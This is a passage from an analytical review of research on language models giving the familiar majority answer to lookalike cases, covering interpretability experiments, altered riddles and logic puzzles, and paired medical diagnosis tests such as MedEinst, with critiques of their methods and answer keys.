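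The remembered answer was also more common when the two answers were similar in meaning, reaching almost 45% for the most similar pairs in Pythia-6.9B. This is only a correlation across prompts, but it is discouraging for lookalike cases, where the right answer often resembles the majority answer, as with two doses of the same drug.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia but had much less success with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the attention head that most favoured the prompt's answer, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer, raised the share of remembered answers only from 15% to 22%. Newer models may spread this work over more heads, or the method may fail to find the right ones.

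Rewording the prompt had as large an effect on GPT-2 as altering its heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second half of the prompt with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the share of remembered answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to the model's internals. The original prompts also covered a narrow range of subjects. More than half concerned vehicles or computers and electronics, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". None concerned pets or animals. Boosting the same two heads made the remembered answer win in only three subject areas, all related to vehicles or technology.

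The cat's dose also differs from these prompts because the model can copy "Google" from the prompt, but it has to recall the right answer for a cat. Negation is a closer match, because "not" rules out the usual answer without supplying a new one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) traces how the negation reaches the last token. It looks separately for the components that suppress the original answer, those that promote the right category of answer, and those that favour particular alternatives. If the cat's dose works similarly, a model that only suppressed the dog's dose might give some other dose instead of a warning.

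### A patient's sex as an internal signal

Most of these experiments used trivia or invented facts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used patching in OLMo-7B-Instruct to study real patient groups. When asked to describe a patient with multiple sclerosis, the model made the patient female 94% of the time, while about 76% of actual US patients are female. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, it made the patient female 98% of the time, compared with 64% of actual patients.

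The researchers took the internal values that the model computed for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them into the MLP of layer 18, at the end of the disease's name. At normal strength, this did not change the patient's sex in the model's descriptions. At double strength or more, every description was of a man, and the rest of the text changed little. Information about race was more spread out, and the researchers could alter it only partly.

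They then took hospital notes on 1,000 women with anxiety, replaced the words that revealed the patient's sex, and patched a male or female signal into the model. The patch affected whether the model judged a patient to be at risk of depression, which is causal evidence that an internal signal marking a group of patients can alter a clinical answer. However, they measured how far the predictions for men and women differed and did not check which were right, so the experiment does not demonstrate a majority-answer error. They also doubled the signal's strength, so the result may overstate its influence in ordinary use.

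### From birds to penguins

A model needs defaults because no one has written down every fact about every animal. For example, if birds have some property, robins probably have it too. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested whether models extend a property to robins because robins are birds or because they resemble birds. They asked four models (2 to 9 billion parameters) questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. "Daxable" is a made-up word, so the models could not have already learned the answer.

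The questions covered members and non-members of each category, some similar to it and some not. A bee is more similar to the bird category than a penguin is (0.92 against 0.82) on a measure based on human judgements, so the two explanations sometimes predict different answers.

Category membership and similarity both affected the answers. With the similar and dissimilar non-members chosen by this measure, the models gave the answer implied by category membership for 79 to 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But among both members and non-members, they gave "yes" a higher probability when the similarity was high. Overall, the rank correlation between similarity and the probability of "yes" was 0.59 to 0.68.

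To find out why, the researchers located the part of the models' vectors that seemed to carry the judgement "B is a kind of A". They swapped this part between questions and counted how often the answer changed as it would if it depended only on membership. It did so in 80 to 85% of cases on a balanced set of questions, but in only 63 to 67% when similarity and membership implied opposite answers. This part of the vectors therefore responds to similarity as well as membership. With a different measure of similarity, based on how people use words, the drop was only 3 to 5 points.

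This mixing is a problem for lookalikes because they resemble the majority case. A fact about dogs might influence an answer about cats even in a model that never confuses the two animals. Rodriguez and colleagues did not test this directly, because their questions started from broad categories such as birds and never went from one animal to a close relative. They also used made-up properties, which have no known exceptions, so the study shows how a default forms but not whether a stored exception can override it.

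Linguists call statements like "birds can fly", which hold in general but allow exceptions, *generics*. *Penguins Don't Fly* (2022) describes how a system that treats generics as universal wrongly infers that penguins can fly because they are birds. Collections of general knowledge for AI systems rarely listed exceptions, so the researchers built a program that generated 6,297 exceptions for about 650 generics.

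The reverse mistake is to let an exception overturn the general rule. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024) tested seven open models for this. After a model accepted that birds fly, the researchers told it that penguins don't and asked again whether birds fly. The right answer is still yes. As controls, they replaced the exception with a supporting example ("Owls fly") or an irrelevant fact about hoes. Tests like these can check whether making a model more alert to exceptions has made it worse at the general rule.

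### Stating a rule and applying it

Ortu, Dotsinski, Huang, Ahsan, Rodriguez and their colleagues examined models with at most 9 billion parameters. None of these researchers took a real lookalike case that a model got wrong, such as the cat's dose, and corrected the answer by changing the model's internals. Outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial models, so the evidence about those models comes from comparing their answers to different questions.

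*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested knowledge and reasoning separately in six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One item describes a 68-year-old woman with diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Metformin is a common diabetes drug, but in people with severe kidney disease it can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The models had to decide whether the description supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim that the treatment will control her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. They separately judged whether her dose is contraindicated.

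The models answered only 4% of items of this type correctly, which require combining facts about the drug, dose and patient. Yet all except a small Llama model got at least 96% of the matching true-or-false questions right. Across all four types of item, the models averaged 25% on the items and 91.8% on the true-or-false questions. When the researchers repeated an item, 87% of the replies agreed on average, so the errors were mostly systematic.

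The real gap is probably smaller. The answer key for the metformin item is "contradicts", but "leaves open" is defensible because the paper defines a contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true, and a drug can control a patient's blood sugar and still endanger her. For another type of item, the key is "contradicts" but the paper's discussion treats "neutral" as correct. Each type also had only ten items.

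The true-or-false question was also much easier because it named the kidney problem and its danger, so the model only had to recognise the exception, not think of it. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its study of how models recall words. A word is *available* if the model recognises it and can produce it with a small hint, but *accessible* only if the model can produce it on demand. The warning about metformin was available to most of the models, but they may not have recalled it when they judged the treatment.

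A gap between describing the right strategy and carrying it out also appears outside medicine. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested models in a simulated market where location matters. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 19 to 33% of cases, depending on the prompt, but carried it out in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini, a newer model, carried it out in 7 to 26% of cases.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, ran a better-controlled test on more recent models. They used GPT-5.5 to turn Korean exam questions into new ones that require the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. In some, one rule is relevant and the model must judge whether the case meets its condition. In others, two or more rules compete, such as a principle and its exception, and the model must decide which one governs the case. After human checks, 287 questions remained. Thirty of the original exam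 questions had new versions of both kinds, which allows a matched comparison.

| Model | One rule, matched | Competing rules, matched | One rule, all | Competing rules, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.3% | 81.7% | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7% | 58.3% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0% | 56.7% | 64.1% | 60.3% |
| A.X K1 | 51.7% | 21.7% | 56.4% | 37.3% |

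Competing rules made the matched questions harder for seven of the eight models tested, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, so the difficulty is not inherent in language models. Claude Sonnet 5.5's drop on the matched questions is only three or four of the 30 sets, though the full collection shows a similar drop. GPT-5.5 wrote and audited the questions, which might favour its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol.

Kim and colleagues then put the relevant facts in the prompt. With one rule to apply, accuracy rose to at least 83% for every model but the weakest. With competing rules, it reached only 63 to 94%. Many of the remaining errors therefore can't come from missing knowledge. Stating how the rules relate, for instance which is the principle and which the exception, raised accuracy by another 3 to 15 points. Because the experiment changed only the prompt, it doesn't show which internal step had failed.

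A model with the rule in its prompt can still miss the one detail that triggers it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt told it to assume that they were, read from left to right, and change its answer on reaching a counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. A single negative number among hundreds of positive ones is much like the word "cat" in a long account of a pet's diet and habits.

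## Tests with altered versions of familiar puzzles

In a riddle that circulates widely online, someone must choose between a room on fire, a room with an assassin and a room with lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are the safest choice because they have starved to death. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tried a version in which the lions had gone only three days without food. Versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude from 2024 and 2025 all still chose the lions. One explained that "Lions that haven't eaten in 3 days would be dead". Lions often go that long between meals, so the model had reproduced the original riddle's reasoning as well as its answer.

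The original riddle is the majority case, the altered one is the lookalike, and "three days" is the distinguishing detail. Puzzles like this give unusually clean evidence of majority-answer errors. The originals are almost certainly in the training data, and researchers can check by asking a model to recite them. The two versions differ by only a few words, but those words reverse the answer. Solving the altered version takes only everyday knowledge, so a model seldom fails for lack of a fact. Two nearly identical questions with different right answers make up a *paired test*, which researchers also use in medicine.

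An early test of this kind, MemoTrap, used famous sayings. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu entered it in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks that larger models do worse, and it took third prize in the second round, according to the contest's announcement. In one item, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". The model fails if it gives "fonder" a higher probability than "heavy". *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that in most model families, larger models did steadily worse. This is better evidence than the overshadowing experiments that larger models can make the error more often, though only for models of that period. The test could also fail a model wrongly, since one that began with "fonder" might still have ended the sentence with "heavy".

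### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer became the right one. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which is the day after he arrived.

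The researchers asked each of nine models all 60 questions ten times. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The table shows each model's scores and the share of the original riddles it could reproduce almost word for word.

| Model | Originals recited | Originals solved | Altered versions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
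| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

For the recitation test, each model received the first 40% of a riddle's words and had to continue it exactly. All but one of the models that could recite more than a quarter of the riddles did worse on the altered versions than the three that could recite few. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered most of the altered versions correctly. For individual riddles, when a model's recitation was one standard deviation closer to the original wording, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high.

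Fascendini and colleagues distinguish recalling a riddle's answer from applying a riddle-solving style to anything that looks like a riddle. One original riddle is "Feed me I live, give me water I die", and the answer is fire. In the altered version, water makes the thing thrive, so the answer is a plant or another living thing. A model that answers "fire" has probably recalled the original answer, which is a majority-answer error. A model that invents a new play on words has applied the style. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick or a non-literal meaning. That figure includes both kinds of mistake, and the paper doesn't report how many wrong answers were the original ones. The recitation results suggest that recall caused at least some of the errors.

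The grading also hid some recall of the original puzzles, because it accepted any answer that logically worked. A model could say that the cowboy's horse was named Sunday and still be marked correct on the version in which he leaves on Monday.

Unlike the models, people found the altered versions easier than the originals. The researchers gave 100 adults six of the questions each, and the adults solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions. They looked for a trick in 63.3% of the originals but only 11.6% of the altered versions, whereas the models did so in 82.7% and 49.7%.

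### Logic puzzles made easy

The lion riddle is one of 149 variants that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote from 25 well-known puzzles and tested on 11 models. The models solved nearly all the originals. o3 scored highest on the variants, at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and five small open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%. The paper is named after the main failure, in which a model confidently reproduces a memorised solution, or the reasoning behind one, that no longer fits the puzzle.

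The researchers divided 50 written solutions from the open models into steps, each with a premise and a conclusion, to find where the reasoning went wrong. About half the steps were sound. In another 25 to 35%, the model reached a wrong conclusion by reasoning badly from a correct premise or starting from a false one. Among the faulty premises, the most common were true but didn't support the conclusion (24 to 27%), followed by assumptions that the puzzle gave no grounds for (21 to 23%) and misstatements of the puzzle (18 to 22%). These categories don't show whether the final answer was the one to the original puzzle, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of majority-answer errors. GPT-4o sorted the steps and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

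The researchers also wrote a structured prompt in which they told the model to read the problem twice, list the given information, show every step and check the answer against the question. They forbade it to use memorised solutions or assume anything unstated. This prompt raised the open models' scores by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best of them still got only 56.4% of the variants right.

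These scores probably overstate the error rates somewhat, because some expected answers are debatable. In the lion variant, the expected answer is the burning room, on the grounds that the fires are in fireplaces. In another variant, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. Graders marked other plausible explanations wrong.

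Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, came closer to counting majority-answer errors directly. They made small edits to 97 famous puzzles so that the answers became obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver has to work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

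Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to become the same colour, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must also be zero. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4. None is a multiple of 3, so none can reach zero, and the answer is no. The edited puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

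OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the edited version, but it used the arithmetic of remainders that the original requires and never mentioned the simple pairing. Partly recalling a known solution can therefore also produce a right answer.

Every model did worse on the easy versions. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3, from 93.8% to 62.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75.3% to 19.6% for GPT-4o. Human annotators then read the solutions of eight models. The clearest cases of a model giving the majority answer were wrong solutions that almost exactly matched the one for the original puzzle. These made up 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 solutions, 22 of o1's and 31 of GPT-4o's.

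Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the edited puzzles with the same logic but a new setting, to check whether the models could do the easy reasoning at all. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models in this comparison did better without the familiar wording. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors but not all of them, since the models still got many of the rewritten puzzles wrong.

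### Newer models and models that reason first

Malek and colleagues found that newer models and those trained to reason generally did better on the easy versions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found much the same when comparing o3 with GPT-4o, but those models differ in more than whether they reason before answering. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made a fairer comparison by testing several models with reasoning switched on and off. On 80 altered puzzles, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-235B from 64.5% to 38.0% and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73.3% to 52.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. All 80 questions derive from only ten puzzles, so a few of those puzzles could have had a large effect on the results.

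Models could notice the altered condition and still fail, because they often explained it away in their written reasoning. One puzzle concerned a pair of rabbits that were "permanently infertile", so their number could never grow. A model decided that they must be temporarily infertile, which turned the problem back into the famous puzzle whose answer is the Fibonacci sequence. An automatic judge found that Qwen3-235B understood the conditions in 97.4% of its attempts with reasoning on, more than with reasoning off.

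On the riddles from 2026, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the altered versions than the older GPT-4.1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used an extended reasoning mode, so the results may understate what these models can do. However, they left the Gemini models on default settings, and in another study Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more than 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer even when set to low effort. So some of its lead might come from reasoning that the researchers didn't see.

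*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each averaged only 86%.

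Nearly all of this 11-percentage-point gap comes from the variants. Requiring four right answers to the same question lowers the five models' average only from 96.9% to 95.5%, while requiring four right answers to every question in the family lowers it to 85.8%. The models did worse on whole families mostly because they had more chances to slip. If each family consisted of four unrelated questions of the same difficulty, the average would be about 83%, so the drop isn't evidence that the changes in wording confused the models. The gap also doesn't measure majority-answer errors, because the variants keep the logic of the first question, unlike an altered riddle that reverses it.

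Visual perception was a much larger problem. Families that mainly test vision make up 38% of the total but account for 57% of the five models' shortfall on the stricter measure. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects in a picture. The model answered the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise in only 8% of wrong answers. These mistakes make up less than 1% of all answers, but most questions gave a model no opportunity to make them, so they could be much more frequent on altered puzzles.

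Reasoning now seems to help with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 63.1% to 83.7% for reasoning and language questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision questions. Scores have also risen quickly between generations, from 51.7% for GPT-5.5 to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This gap overstates the progress, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of seven older models, including GPT-5.5, had got wrong. The newest models probably make fewer majority-answer errors on puzzles than 2025 models did, especially when they reason first. But the four studies of altered riddles and puzzles from 2025 and 2026 didn't test the newest models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

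### The objection that these are trick questions

A model may fail an altered puzzle because it made a reasonable guess about what the user meant. Asking "How is this possible?" about a man who arrives on Sunday and leaves on Monday suggests there is something odd to explain. A user who sends a slightly wrong version of a famous puzzle may also have misremembered it, in which case the answer to the famous version is the useful one.

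In one variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". All the ants go clockwise, so the expected answer for the chance of a collision is zero. In the original puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in two of the eight equally likely combinations, so the chance of a collision is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4. Three leading models answered 3/4 for the variant too. One of their answers included a note interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a sensible way to handle such garbled wording.

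Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that looking for a trick is rational if nearly every text that resembles a riddle contains one. They reply that the model still hasn't checked whether the particular question requires a trick. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it doesn't show that the guess was bad. That depends on how likely a misquotation is compared with a deliberate change. A misquotation is plausible for the ants but much less so for the chameleons, because the version with 15 purple ones is a good question as it stands.

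The human results offer some support for the tests, since people given the same wording mostly answered it literally. But they solved only half of the original riddles, so many probably had no memorised answer to resist. People can make the same mistake when a familiar answer is available. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) found that people fell for some trick questions and that their wrong answers were often similar to the models'. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

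Jang and colleagues tested the objection more directly by telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no typing errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. On altered competition mathematics problems, this note raised accuracy from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%, depending on its wording. Without the note, the model solved 72.8% of the original problems. If it had mainly been correcting what looked like the user's mistakes, the note should have helped far more.

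A charitable reading also can't justify a false statement, such as the claim that lions die after three days without food. If a question seems to contain a mistake, the model can point it out, as one did with the ants. If it answers a different question instead, a user who meant exactly what they wrote gets a wrong answer and no warning.

### From puzzles to patients and pets

Altered puzzles test only whether a model uses a detail whose meaning is plain, because everything needed to solve them is in the question or in common knowledge. The right drug dose for a cat is in neither, so a model could solve every puzzle and still recommend a poisonous dose because it lacks or fails to retrieve information about how cats process the drug.

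Puzzles also differ from real subpopulations in how much text supports the correct answer. A famous riddle appears in nearly the same words on many websites, and its altered version may appear nowhere. Cats, children and people with rare diseases have their own textbooks and specialists, so a model can draw on material that contradicts the majority answer. That could make the error less common than it is in puzzles. But the distinguishing detail may be harder to pick out in a patient's case, where it can be one finding among dozens, than in a puzzle's two or three short sentences. Fascendini and colleagues and Jang and colleagues both leave open whether their results extend to other subjects, so error rates for patients and animals have to be measured with questions about them.

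## Common diseases diagnosed in place of rare or atypical ones

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a model two versions of a case that differ in a single sentence, and it diagnosed a pneumothorax both times. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and collapses it. The patient in both versions is a 22-year-old man who smokes and has a sudden stabbing pain in his chest, a racing heart and too little oxygen in his blood. In the first version, he and a relative have each had a spontaneous pneumothorax, so he probably has another. In the second, he instead once had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and travel to the lungs. A pulmonary embolism, in which such a clot blocks an artery in the lung, is then a leading possibility.

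MedEinst is a paired test with 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. Its name refers to the Einstellung effect, the psychologists' term for a familiar method that keeps people from seeing a better one. The pairs come from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients with a probability attached to each possible diagnosis. Chen and colleagues built them in four steps:

1. They kept only patients for whom the probabilities of the true diagnosis and its closest rival differed by less than 0.5%.
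2. A language model turned each patient's symptoms and history into a first-person account, which became the ordinary case.
3. A language model found the phrase that most favoured the true diagnosis over its rival. It picked a comparable fact from a reference list for the rival disease and rewrote that one sentence, which produced the altered case.
4. Three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged whether the altered account supported the rival diagnosis. A pair stayed in the test if at least two of them agreed that it did.

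Four physicians then checked 1,500 of the pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether both accounts are plausible and whether the diagnoses are appropriate. They reportedly passed 96.1%. That figure must be slightly too high, because a pair had to meet every criterion to pass and one criterion had a pass rate of only 94.3%. The physicians did not diagnose the patients themselves, so there is no human score for comparison.

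The main measure is the *trap rate*:

trap rate = pairs where the model gives the ordinary diagnosis to both versions / pairs where it diagnoses the ordinary version correctly

The trap rate excludes pairs where the model failed to diagnose the ordinary case. GPT-5 solved 54.3% of the ordinary cases and had a trap rate of 51.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53.6% and had a trap rate of 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 42.1% and had a trap rate of 43.0%.

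A model that doesn't repeat the common diagnosis can still be wrong. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed the ordinary version in about 2,920 pairs. For the altered version, it repeated the same diagnosis in about 1,520 of those pairs (52%), switched to the right one in about 850 (29%), and gave a different wrong diagnosis in the remaining 560 (19%). The table below shows the same breakdown for other models.

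| Model | Ordinary cases solved | Of those, altered version also solved | Of those, trapped | Of those, third diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 47.8% | 26% | 47% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0% | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 26% | 54% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
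| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

### Whether stronger models are easier to trap

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models fall into the trap more easily because they have learned the usual patterns so well that they overlook evidence that contradicts those patterns. Their results only partly support this. Among the ten general-purpose models they tested, accuracy on ordinary cases and trap rate have a correlation of 0.76, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro high on both. The correlation drops to 0.49 when the five language models built for medicine are included.

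Comparing models of different sizes within a family gives mixed results. The trap rate for Qwen3 falls from 54% at 14 billion parameters to 43% at 32 billion, and stays there at 235 billion. For Lingshu, a medical model, it rises from 37% at 7 billion to 54% at 32 billion. The paper finds no meaningful correlation between size and robustness, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that scaling makes the problem worse.

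The trap rate is also a poor way to compare models, because a model can lower it by making other mistakes. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate of the 15 language models, but mainly because it so often gave a third diagnosis that was neither the original nor the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate is nine points lower than GPT-5's, yet both models solved 29% of the altered cases whose ordinary versions they had solved. Apart from Gemini 2.5 Pro, all the general-purpose models solved between 26% and 29%. So the stronger models were mostly no worse at the altered cases, but their wrong answers were more likely to repeat the original diagnosis.

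### What the models wrote before they went wrong

To find out why models fell into the trap, the researchers examined the written reasoning of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They sorted the errors into three types:

- *Blindness*: the reasoning never mentions the distinguishing detail.
- *Underthinking*: the model mentions the detail but settles on the usual diagnosis without testing it against the detail.
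- *Overthinking*: the model invents an explanation that makes the detail fit the usual diagnosis.

For GPT-5, the shares were about 35% blindness, 43% underthinking and 22% overthinking. (The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the errors in which the model had mentioned the detail, but all three add up to 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors.) GPT-5 classified the errors, including its own, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

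If these shares are right, GPT-5 had noted the detail in nearly two-thirds of its errors, so pointing the detail out would address only a minority of them. Overthinking closely resembles what Jang and colleagues saw when a model explained away the infertile rabbits.

### How far the altered cases settle the diagnosis

A previous blood clot doesn't rule out a pneumothorax the way the word "cat" rules out a dog. It makes an embolism more likely, but the man in the example is still a young smoker with sharp chest pain and an affected relative, so a doctor would order a scan. By base-rate arithmetic, answering "pneumothorax" is a majority-answer error only if the previous clot makes an embolism more likely than a pneumothorax. The system that Chen and colleagues built to reduce these errors treats the clot as ruling out a pneumothorax, which is medically wrong.

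The checks on the test don't fully establish that its answer key is correct. The judge models had to decide whether the new diagnosis was "plausible and likely", but not whether it was more likely than the old one. Physicians confirmed that the diagnoses were appropriate in nearly all the pairs they reviewed, so most of the answer key is probably sound. But some of the answers marked as falling into the trap may be defensible, and no one has counted how many.

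All three judge models were also tested, which should have given them an advantage, because each pair in the test had been accepted by at least two of them. Yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had trap rates above 50%. Their votes suggest that the models could often recognise the right diagnosis when it was given to them but did not produce it themselves. The metformin warning in Jullien and colleagues' study showed a similar gap between recognising an exception and recalling it.

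Using nearly tied cases limits the results in two ways. First, it makes the test much harder than ordinary practice, which helps explain why the best model solved only 54% of the unaltered cases. We therefore can't use GPT-5's trap rate to estimate how often it would misdiagnose real patients. Second, the selection doesn't ensure that the ordinary diagnosis is more common than its rival. A trapped model has failed to change its answer when a detail changed, but that answer may have been the rarer disease.

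The results for individual diseases don't clearly show whether models diagnose common diseases in place of rarer ones. High trap rates for pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms overlap with those of anxiety and flu, are consistent with that pattern, but rates were also high for pneumonia, which is common. The paper attributes the high rates to associations in the training data but doesn't compare trap rates with how common each disease is. All 49 diseases are fairly frequent in emergency medicine, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect in rare diseases remains unexplored.

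The trap rate also misses errors in the opposite direction. A model that always answers "embolism" for a patient like this one gets the ordinary case wrong and the altered case right. The pair then drops out of the calculation, even though the model ignored the distinguishing detail just as completely. Scoring each pair in both directions would catch these errors.

### Details that rule out the usual diagnosis

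In Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, the deciding details leave less room for argument. The researchers wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each designed to prompt a familiar response that is wrong in that case. They used three methods:

- A detail makes the usual answer impossible. One patient takes a blood thinner and has become less alert, which normally suggests bleeding in the brain and calls for a CT scan of the head. But this patient has no brain, so the right answer is to gather more information.
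- The question withholds something a doctor would need before acting, and one option is to ask for it. That option appears in 53 of the questions.
- A measurement is near or just past the usual threshold for treatment, but the patient's circumstances mean that the threshold doesn't apply.

The questions require only knowledge that medical students learn early, so most mistakes should come from failing to apply that knowledge. Five physicians averaged 66%. Among the models, all from early 2025 or before, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. In a question about an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 followed the usual rule of measuring again and proposed using a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

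In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, an overlapping team (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) later gave the same questions to newer models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' average. The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong. Over 15 attempts at each of these questions, Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of them and reliably wrong on 25%.

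The human average comes from only five physicians and is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 55% to 75%), so the study could miss a modest difference between a model and doctors. The first team had also put the questions online, so some newer models may have trained on them. Still, models trained to reason did much better than other models, which matches the general trend in the puzzle studies.

This seems to contradict the MedEinst finding that strong models are easier to trap. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the physicians on the 100 questions but had a trap rate of 61% on MedEinst. The most likely explanation is that the tests require different skills. Once a model has noticed that the patient has no brain, simple logic rules out a brain bleed. An old blood clot doesn't rule out any diagnosis, so the model has to weigh it against everything else in the account. Most details in real diagnosis are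 like the clot. The 100 questions also have no ordinary versions to compare them with, so they can't be used to measure a trap rate, and doctors rarely see patients this unusual.

### Missing a rare disease without naming a common one

When a model fails to diagnose a rare disease, it may have named the common disease that the rare one resembles, which is a majority-answer error. It may instead have named a different rare disease, or one that doesn't fit the patient at all. Benchmarks for rare diseases usually report only how often the right answer appears, so they don't distinguish between these mistakes.

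*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu et al., 2026) tested five open models on real hospital patients. A search of 1,000 patients' notes for mentions of rare diseases, checked by four medical students, yielded 145 patients with 192 diagnoses between them. The models were given the symptoms and other findings from each patient's discharge summary and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. Llama 3.3 70B did best, ranking the right disease first 20.3% of the time and including it in its ten guesses 40.1% of the time. A medical model built on an earlier version of Llama scored 9.5% and 26.3%.

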